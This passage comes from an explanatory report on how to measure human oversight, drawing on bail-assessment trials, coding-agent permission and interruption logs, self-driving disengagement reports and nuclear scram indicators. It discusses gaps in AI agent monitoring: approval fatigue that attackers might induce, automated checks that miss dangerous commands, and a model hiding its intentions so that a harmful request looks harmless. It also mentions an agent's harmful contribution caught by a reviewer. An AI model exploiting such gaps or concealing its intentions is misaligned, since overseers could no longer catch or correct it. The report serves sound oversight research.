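| Estimated catch rate | 50% | 83% |
| True catch rate | 50% | 50% |

If the reviewers share blind spots, they agree so often that both look much better than they are. The estimate also leaves out any defects that neither could ever see. If instead one reviewer concentrates on payslips and the other on addresses, they will find few of the same defects, and the formula will overestimate how many they both missed.

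An organisation can make shared blind spots less likely by choosing two reviewers who work differently. One might follow the usual procedure while the other recalculates the claim from the original documents without seeing the model's recommendation. The second reviewer also has to examine the files that the first one stopped, or the overlap between their lists will be too small. Experts should confirm that everything on both lists is a defect, because false stops distort the counts. When two similar reviewers agree almost completely, it is safer to treat the estimated number of defects as a minimum.

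### Randomised comparisons of judges and risk scores

None of these methods directly shows whether using both a person and a machine leads to better decisions than using either alone. Researchers studied this question in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends one of the two options. Court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even.

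*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used the trial to define precisely what a good decision is. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if the person would commit a new crime when released, and *Y*(1) be 1 if they would do so when detained. The two values together determine the type of case. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a similar trial, adds a "backlash" group, who would commit a crime only under the stricter decision. The last column of the table applies the same idea to a reviewer who can stop an action.

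| Kind of case | *Y*(0), if released | *Y*(1), if detained | Equivalent for an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | The action is harmless, so a stop is unnecessary |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | A stop prevents the harm |
| Risky | 1 | 1 | The harm happens with or without a stop |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | The stop causes the harm |

In this notation, an overseer's catch rate for harms they could prevent is the probability that they stop a case in which *Y*(0) = 1 and *Y*(1) = 0. Let *D*(1) be the judge's decision with the assessment and *D*(0) the decision without it, where 1 means detention. The assessment's effect on cases of preventable harm is the average of *D*(1) − *D*(0) among them.

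Nobody can observe both *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) for the same person. Imai and colleagues therefore assumed that the assessment affects the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that detention never causes a crime, which rules out backlash. With the random assignment, these assumptions are enough to determine whether the assessment makes detention more or less likely in each kind of case. To estimate by how much, they also had to assume that their data contained everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour. This last assumption may be false, because defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job or family. The researchers also calculated how their results would change if it were false.

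The assessment had little overall effect. The 1,891 cases were split almost equally into two groups, and the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each. The assessment did, however, change some decisions about who went free. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge disagreed with the tool's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 25 per cent after seeing it.

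Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare decisions with and without the assessment using fewer assumptions. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then offended, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail demands directly, but because the assignment was random, about the same share of people in both groups would have behaved well if released. Suppose each group had 1,000 people, and the judge released 600 who behaved well in the group with the assessment and 580 in the group without it. Then the judge made about 20 fewer unnecessary bail demands with the assessment, however many people in each group would have behaved well if released.

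On this measure, the assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary bail demands than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. The tool and the judge generally didn't differ significantly in how often they would have released someone who went on to offend.

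Whether the judge's decisions were better overall than the tool's depends on how bad an unnecessary bail demand is compared with a wrong release. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was preferable only if an unnecessary demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. The data are preliminary and come from one county, and the tool is a simple formula based on age and criminal history, so the results don't show how judges would compare with a better system.

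In the trial behind *Triage Score*, which covered 9,855 cases in Utah, the judges were generally harsher than the tool. They demanded cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 52.7 per cent of cases without the assessment and 46.1 per cent with it. Imai and colleagues found that their evaluation of the judges varied substantially with how heavily they weighted the harms of bail, of new crimes, and of detaining someone who would have behaved well. Two people could therefore accept all the data and still disagree about whether the assessment helped.

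An organisation could use the same design without letting a machine decide anything alone. The benefits office would hide the model's recommendation on a random half of the files, have the reviewer decide all of them, and track the outcomes. It would learn whether the recommendation helps the reviewer and could estimate a range for how well the model would do by itself. This takes many files and reliable outcome data. The result is an average over all the reviewer's work, so the office would still need seeded tests to find out which kinds of defect the reviewer misses.

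## What do the logs of AI agents show?

Coding agents leave many more records of human decisions than a court or a benefits office does. They may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and the user can also stop them at any point between requests.

### Asking permission and interrupting

In manual mode, Claude Code pauses for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent is about to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows a description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, approve it and turn off prompts for such commands, approve it and leave later checks to software, or refuse it. A user who refuses can type a reason, which the agent receives, but the permission entry in the log has no field for it.

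If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves that choice as a rule. If the agent then runs the tests 300 more times, the log will contain one human decision and 300 automatic ones. OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work freely. By default, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go outside that area, such as to change files elsewhere or use a blocked network connection, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

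Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. Developers usually count these interruptions per turn, which is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. A turn can contain many actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agents took about 2 million actions in response to 229,000 messages, or roughly nine per message. At that ratio, somebody who interrupts 9 per cent of turns interrupts about one action in 100.

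### Experienced users interrupt more often

The largest study of such interruptions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

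Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". This is plausible, since someone who never looked at the screen would rarely interrupt anything.

But part of the rise in interruptions could come from objections that would otherwise have been logged as rejections. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it at the approval prompt, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. To find out whether experienced users object more often overall, we would need to count rejections and interruptions together.

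The experienced users may also have differed from new users from the start. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

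The growth in automatic approval is also ambiguous. Anthropic suggests that it reflects steadily growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

### Does a stop for slowness show oversight of risk?

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the reasons Anthropic lists.

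| Reason for interrupting | Share | Had the user noticed a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Possibly, but the correction may concern a harmless mistake |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Probably not, unless "too much" included something harmful |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | Possibly, if they wanted to keep a risky step for themselves |
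| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |
| Other reasons | 32% | Unknown |

None of the listed reasons is about danger. A user who stops an agent because it is slow was evidently paying attention to its progress, and was able and willing to stop it. That is some evidence of causal power and self-control, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but it isn't evidence that the user would recognise a dangerous command.

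The interruption rate therefore supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that many experienced users watch what their agents are doing. To support a claim about risk, someone would have to grade each interruption by what the agent was about to do. Corrections would be the best place to start, because an instruction like "use the other database" might only express a preference or might prevent the loss of a company's records.

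Anthropic also studied its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because the success rate rose, the fall in interventions is more likely to be due to a better system than to tired overseers. However, that rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which of them succeeded. An agent can also take an unsafe step while completing a task successfully.

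### What the independent logs add

Baumann and colleagues found a lower interruption rate in their Claude Code sessions, about 4.5 per cent of turns, and it stayed stable over time. They also counted the objections users wrote after a turn had ended. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of messages, so interruptions were only a small part of the disagreement. These later objections are a weaker safeguard because the agent has already acted. They can get a badly named function fixed, but they can't stop the agent from deleting a database.

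In 41 per cent of the sessions in the same data, the agent wrote almost all the code that the user kept, a practice called vibe coding. Users interrupted and objected at similar rates in these sessions and in the others. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, a manager could not have detected the difference from the intervention rates alone.

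Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic calls these pauses an important kind of oversight. They can prevent mistakes, but Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of them and asked for approval or confirmation before an action in only 11 per cent. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer pauses for clarification, in about 3 per cent of turns, perhaps because they studied different users or counted differently.

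The number of questions also depends on the product's settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, the automatic mode that Claude Code now uses by default encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If the agent stopped to ask fewer questions after this mode became the default, that wouldn't mean that it had become more certain or that its user had become less attentive.

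### Why 97 per cent approval is hard to interpret

Anthropic began making automatic mode the default in August, and justified the change with new figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. Anthropic thinks that many people approve commands by reflex. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" when people face so many requests that they stop examining them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI company Perplexity also regards approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that attackers might try to cause it deliberately.

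Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97 per cent approval rate doesn't establish approval fatigue. At OpenAI, an automated reviewer refused about 1 per cent of similar requests, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). If one request in 100 deserves a refusal, users who refuse three in 100 could be refusing every bad one.

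The rejected plans show that users don't agree to everything, but rejecting a plan is an easier decision than rejecting a command. The option reads "No, keep planning", and users who pick it may only want a different design. Plans are also easier to understand than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few had both problems.

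Many commands never reach a person for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. The 97 per cent therefore covers only requests that still reached a person.

### One dangerous command in each session

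Anthropic needed a seeded test to find out what users would have caught. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a special test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

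Only 143 testers stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The Wilson interval runs from about 12 to 16 per cent, so chance can't explain the low rate. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

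Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check, which blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
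| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These results are much better evidence about oversight than the 97 per cent figure, but they may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to protect. A programmer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully than they did, though one with a deadline might read less carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was defending a product change that lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The comparison leaves out false stops, so it doesn't measure how much sound work the testers or the check would have blocked.

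People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and about 6 per cent of those the task required.

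Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were defects, and people find targets more easily when they are common, as with weapons in baggage scans. But some participants may have been happy to have the lounge pass, so approving it didn't always mean missing a defect, whereas approving a destructive command does.

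Another group in Yan's study wrote their own rules in advance, and mostly told the assistant to ask them each time. When it asked about one of the seven actions, they approved 67 per cent of the requests, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to approve everything. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully random, but the result suggests that people can insist on being asked and still approve most of the requests.

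### Checking the two-reviewer estimate

Anthropic's test also allows us to check the capture-recapture estimate, because here we know the true total: there was exactly one dangerous command per session, or 1,053. Treating the testers as one reviewer and the automated check as the other gives

143 × 937 ÷ 137 ≈ 978.

The estimated total is only 7 per cent too low, but the error is much larger for the commands that both the testers and the check missed. Together they found 943 commands, so the formula implies that both missed 35, but both actually missed 110. An organisation that used this method to estimate the remaining danger would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

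The software check blocked 96 per cent of the commands that testers stopped, but only 88 per cent of those they approved, probably because some commands were more obviously dangerous than others. This is a mild case of shared blind spots, even though one reviewer was a person and the other was software.

### When software makes most of the stops

By November 2026, automatic mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, on every plan. Rules and simple safety criteria settle many actions immediately. A second AI model checks most of the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. If it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

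OpenAI has published the clearest picture of what this does to the records. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 agent actions inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused by the reviewer, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused by the reviewer, after which the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

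The 720 actions outside the sandbox would have required 720 human decisions under manual approval, but only three reached a person with the automated reviewer. The company had only changed who answers the requests, but an auditor comparing the two logs might think that human oversight had almost disappeared, or that the agent had become much safer. The three remaining decisions are also unusual cases, so a user's rejection rate on them can't be compared with the rate under manual approval.

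Conversely, an organisation could wrongly present the software's refusals as human interruptions. A refusal is evidence about the automated check, although the people who chose the check's rules may well exercise a form of control. Like a human stop, a refusal may or may not be justified. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false stop, so the count alone can't show whether the refusals at Gusto were justified.

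The better evidence comes from tests of the check itself, which are easy to run because software doesn't get tired or resent being watched. In Anthropic's study, the check's catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went too far. But the earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real examples. Those were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the set left out any that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

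Both companies therefore still need people for some decisions, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The value of this review depends on how many of the automated check's mistakes a person would catch. In Anthropic's test, the check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them (about 5 per cent). The testers worked without an automated check, and people who know that software has already approved an action might look even less closely.

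People can do better than this figure. In July 2026, a human reviewer caught and refused a harmful contribution that an AI agent had made to a public software project during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). An organisation that relies on people to back up its automated check can plant defects that the check is known to miss and measure how many its reviewers stop.

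## What happened when regulators collected counts of stops?

In 2014 California began requiring firms that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements". A disengagement is a switch from autonomous mode to manual control, usually because the test driver has taken over. Crashes were too rare to reveal much about a small test fleet, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used disengagements as one substitute. It published the firms' reports for about ten years, then replaced the measure in April 2026.

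### Which takeovers counted

Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a takeover counted only if a failure of the technology had been detected or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, firms' annual reports gave the type of road, who or what had started it, and a plain-language account of the cause. The reports also gave each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

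The second situation depends on a judgement about whether safety required the driver to take over. Suppose a driver brakes because the car is approaching a cyclist and hasn't slowed down. One firm reports this because the driver thought it was unsafe to wait. Another runs a simulation, concludes that the car would have braked half a second later, and leaves the takeover out. Both can defend their reading of the rule. Google took the second approach in its first report, which ran to November 2015. The report listed 341 disengagements, 69 of which drivers had started. Google used a simulator to help decide which takeovers were needed for safety. In 13 of the 69, the simulated car hit something.

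Apple's reports show how much the count could depend on a company's interpretation of the reporting rule. Until July 2018 Apple reported nearly every return to manual control, and news stories put its rate at about one disengagement per mile. It then switched to reporting only "important" disengagements, and counted 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved that summer, but not enough to explain a roughly two-thousandfold difference.

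Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, conclude that the state had defined the requirement too loosely for uniform reporting. The DMV later described the old rule as covering "any deactivation", including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the rule's text.

### Easy roads and league tables

Even with an agreed definition, the rate would have depended on where the cars drove. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, followed one self-driving vehicle that delivered mail on a university campus in San Diego. The same safety driver made every intervention. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019, but 283 in the autumn, when students were moving in and starting classes. Paz and colleagues attribute the difference to the busier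 campus. Software updates may also have contributed, but neither the driver nor the vehicle is likely to have become so much worse in a few weeks.

Firms could choose which roads their cars drove on, and that choice could reverse a comparison between firms. In the invented example below, firm A's cars go twice as far between disengagements as firm B's on both kinds of road.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
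|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement on freeways | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per disengagement on city streets | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Freeway miles driven | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| City miles driven | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Total disengagements | 91 | 38 |
| Miles per disengagement overall | 2,198 | 5,263 |

Firm B looks more than twice as good because it mostly drives on freeways. Readers of the California reports couldn't correct for this, because the reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. A reader could count a firm's city disengagements but couldn't tell how far its cars had driven in the city.

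The reports also left out testing in simulations, on private tracks and in other states. In 2019 Waymo, Google's sister company, drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, about four times its California total. A firm could therefore do its hardest testing elsewhere and bring the cars to California when they were ready. Chen and Shladover point out that firms also stopped reporting disengagements and mileage once they moved from testing to commercial service.

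Journalists nevertheless ranked the firms by miles per disengagement each year. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had 110 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent interval for Baidu is about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's is roughly 11,000 to 16,000. The data therefore couldn't show which firm had the lower disengagement rate, let alone which had the safer car.

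The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also used the reports, arguing in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* that the disengagements showed the cars still needed human drivers. This is a better use of the data than a ranking, because a genuine safety takeover shows that a driver thought the car needed help on that occasion. But it gives the worst publicity to the firms that reported most fully.

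### The change of April 2026

The California DMV at first planned to collect more of this information. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (April 2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories of cause. Firms would have had to report a takeover whenever the test driver thought one appropriate, even if a simulation later suggested that it had been unnecessary. The only exceptions were expected takeovers, such as those in a planned test. This would have closed the gap that had let firms interpret the old rule in different ways.

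By December the California DMV had changed its mind. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the change to stakeholders, who argued that firms would have to report many routine deactivations unrelated to safety. They wanted to report system failures instead, and the DMV agreed. The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026), firms also have to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles.

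The California DMV said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wants data on performance problems, not on "conservative safety practices". There is a good argument for this, since if a precautionary takeover brings a firm bad press, the firm has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over. But a year earlier, the department had intended to use the reports when deciding whether a firm could test without a driver.

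The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January 2026 draft of the rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Under the draft, a firm must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover.

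In the cyclist example, every sensor works and the software runs as its engineers intended, but they chose too small a safety margin, and the driver brakes. The firm could classify this as a failure to drive reliably, or as a cautious driver stepping in before anything had gone wrong. If it chooses the second, the takeover won't appear in the reports. Yet this may be the kind of case a regulator most needs to know about, because nothing in the car would detect the mistake and the driver's braking might be the only sign of it.

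The firm's discretion isn't new, since it had to make a similar judgement under the old rule, but the 2025 proposal would have removed most of that discretion by making the driver's own decision the test. The draft allows the DMV to demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a system failure, but the department would first have to learn about a takeover that the firm hadn't classified as a system failure. Reports of hard braking won't reveal the takeover either if they cover only braking by the automated system, since in this example the driver braked.

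The DMV could have avoided the bad publicity without losing the information by requiring firms to record every takeover, drawing a random sample for its own staff to classify, and publishing no rate for individual firms.

### Replaying what the driver prevented

When a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo uses simulation to try to find out.

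Waymo gives its driving software the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, then lets the software continue for a few seconds in simulation. It uses the version the car was running at the time, since a newer one might have learned from the incident. The simulation then checks whether the car's new path crosses anyone else's recorded path. A crossing doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because other people would also have behaved differently. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again because the pedestrian isn't going to cross. The car behind never brakes in the recording, so if Waymo simply replayed it, that car would hit the slowing Waymo. Waymo therefore replaces the other driver's recorded movements with a model of how people react to a braking car, and checks again.

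Schwall and colleagues applied the method to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. In the simulation, 27 disengagements led to contact, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the total. In four of these simulated collisions, the Waymo slowed to turn right and then turned into the path of a driver trying to pass it on the right. In another, late at night, a driver on the wrong side of the road hit the Waymo at 29 miles per hour after it had stopped completely.

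These figures can also be used to estimate how many disengagements the California definition left out. If 27 were less than 0.1 per cent of the total, there were more than 27,000, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's California report for the same year works out to one every 13,219 miles. The places were different, but the definition probably explains most of the gap, because Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement and note that only a tiny fraction happened for safety reasons.

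The replay partly solves the selective labels problem. Its accuracy depends on how well it models other people's reactions, and Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The published results use a single predicted reaction for each situation, although real drivers vary. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. It also built the models and had an interest in the results.

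The replay sorts the stops into two of the four outcomes of oversight, caught defects and false stops. It can't count missed defects, because every simulation starts from a takeover. For example, a car might drift over a lane marking on an empty road while the driver is looking away. The same lapse could be fatal with a lorry in the next lane, but here the driver doesn't take over and the car doesn't hit anything, so Waymo has nothing to replay.

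Some missed defects do show up as collisions, and Schwall and colleagues include every actual contact. But in most of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was stationary, and an attentive operator could hardly have prevented that. Waymo could look for missed defects by starting simulations at random moments when the operator did not take over and adding a vehicle in the next lane. It would need a seeded test on a closed track or in a driving simulator to find out whether the operator was ready to respond.

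### Monitoring data as evidence of performance

Lin, Guo and colleagues generalise from the California reports to other AI systems. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they argue that people often use data collected for monitoring as if somebody had designed it for comparing systems. The data may be accurate and still not support the comparison. They describe four ways this can happen, which apply equally well to a count of overrides in a benefits office:

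| Mismatch | In the disengagement reports | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event isn't the ability in question | A takeover isn't a measure of safe driving | An override isn't a measure of careful review |
| Exposure: the opportunities differ | Firms drove different distances | Reviewers received different numbers of faulty recommendations |
| Domain: the conditions differ | City streets or freeways | Simple claims or disputed ones |
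| Capture and governance: someone with an interest controls the data | The firm decided which takeovers to report | The office decides what counts as an override |

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" as the remedy. Before anyone interprets the data, the evaluator states the claim, the opportunities and conditions it covers, what outcome would support it, how the data were produced and who had access to them. Lin and colleagues also recommend outside audits and replication, because the organisation running a system usually has the best data but the least independence.

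This is good advice, but getting people to follow such a contract is harder than writing one. Lin and colleagues note that the DMV already described its reports as records of individual firms, not comparisons between them. Journalists ranked the firms anyway. Theirs is a position paper without new data, and they acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to apply the contract. They also focus on whether the data support a claim, and say less about how publishing a count can change the behaviour of the people being counted.

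### Reactor shutdowns

The nuclear industry has dealt with that problem for decades. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, usually by inserting all the control rods. The reactor's protection system can start one automatically, or an operator can do so by hand. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used unplanned scrams as one of its performance indicators:

scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours for which the reactor was critical.

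A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80 per cent availability. A score above 3 scrams per 7,000 critical hours moves the plant out of the best category and leads to extra inspection. For a reactor with 8,000 critical hours, three scrams give a score of 2.6 and four give 3.5.

The indicator includes manual scrams. People in the industry worried that this might make operators hesitate to scram a reactor, since an operator at a plant with three scrams would know the consequences of a fourth. This was a concern about what might happen, not a finding that any operator had held back. In 2000 the NRC agreed to try out an alternative that counted unplanned shutdowns instead of scrams. Because every unplanned shutdown would count the same, operators would gain nothing by choosing a slower method. After the trial, the NRC kept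 its original indicator.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, made the opposite choice for one of its indicators. It counted only automatic scrams, and explained that it didn't want to discourage operators from shutting a reactor down by hand. But an operator who sees an automatic scram coming can shut the reactor down manually first. That does no harm to safety, since the reactor shuts down slightly earlier, but the indicator then misses an event it was supposed to count.

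Like WANO's indicator, California's new rule leaves out precautionary stops. But a nuclear plant has little room for interpretation, because the protection system records whether it started a scram. No such instrument shows whether a test driver responded to a system failure or was just being careful. A scram is also hard to hide, since it takes the plant off the grid and the operator has to report it to the NRC within hours, while a takeover on a quiet street may leave no trace outside the firm.

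### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota expects its assembly workers to pull a cord, called the andon cord, often. When a worker notices a problem and pulls it, a light on a board shows where help is needed, and a team leader comes over. The line stops only if they don't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Most pulls are therefore requests for help, and a count of pulls doesn't show how often the line stopped.

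In *Toyota Kata* (2009), the management researcher Mike Rother describes a Toyota plant where the number of cord pulls per shift had dropped. The president called the employees together and gave two possible explanations. Workers might be having problems without asking for help, and he reminded them to pull the cord every time. Or they might be having fewer problems, in which case the plant had more slack than it needed. He asked the group leaders to reduce the stocks of spare parts between work areas until the number of pulls returned to normal.

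The story is an anecdote, but the president's response fit both explanations. With less spare stock, small problems would hold up the next work area and become hard to ignore. He also didn't ask anyone to pull the cord without a reason.

At General Motors' factory in Fremont, California, an uninterrupted line was no evidence of quality. Workers learned that the line must never stop, and they later described cars moving on with parts missing or wrongly fitted, for someone else to repair. The plant closed in 1982. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together two years later with many of the same workers, gave them the cord to stop the line, and soon got much better cars. Toyota also changed the training, management and teamwork, so we can't credit the cord alone.

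### How a count changes the decision to stop

A simple model shows why these incentives matter. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability *p* that an action will cause harm *H*, and that stopping it costs *c* in delay and effort. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *H*.

Now suppose that each stop also costs the overseer a penalty *k*, such as a worse score or an awkward conversation with a manager. The threshold rises to (*c* + *k*) / *H*. A reward *r* for each stop lowers it to (*c* − *r*) / *H*. With a delay cost of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000, the results are:

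| Treatment of stops | The overseer stops an action when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| No penalty or reward | 0.1% |
| Penalty of 9 | 1% |
| Reward of 0.5 | 0.05% |
| Reward of more than 1 | No threshold: stopping always pays |

In the second row, the overseer lets through every action with a risk between 0.1 and 1 per cent, although each is worth stopping. The stops lost this way are mostly precautionary. An overseer who is certain of a disaster will still prevent it, so the organisation may not notice that anything has changed. In the last row, the overseer has a reason to stop even actions that carry no risk. The incentive changes the overseer's response bias, but not their ability to tell a good action from a bad one.

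The first row also helps interpret Waymo's result. If an overseer correctly stops actions that each carry a risk of just over 0.1 per cent, about 999 in 1,000 of those stops will look unnecessary in hindsight. A firm that treated them all as mistakes would train its drivers to wait too long.

The model assumes that overseers care about the whole harm. A test driver would be in the crash too, so a small penalty for stopping may make little difference. A benefits reviewer loses nothing when a claimant wrongly goes without housing support. For that reviewer, *H* might be little more than guilt, and having to write a paragraph explaining a stop could be enough to deter it. Penalties for stopping are therefore likely to do more damage in benefits review than in road testing.

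Policing offers an example of pressure in the other direction, though police stop people rather than machines. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that New York's police department had pressed its officers to make more street stops without enough regard for whether the stops were lawful. Between 2004 and mid-2012 the police made about 4.4 million stops, and 88 per cent led to neither an arrest nor a summons. The pressure doesn't explain all of those, because even a well-founded suspicion is often wrong, but the judge concluded that it contributed to unlawful stops.

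An organisation that set a minimum number of overrides for the people who review its AI would encourage the same behaviour. Reviewers could meet the target without falsifying anything, by changing harmless details or reversing sound decisions near the end of the month. Rewarding them for catching planted defects would be safer, as long as the organisation also counted false stops.

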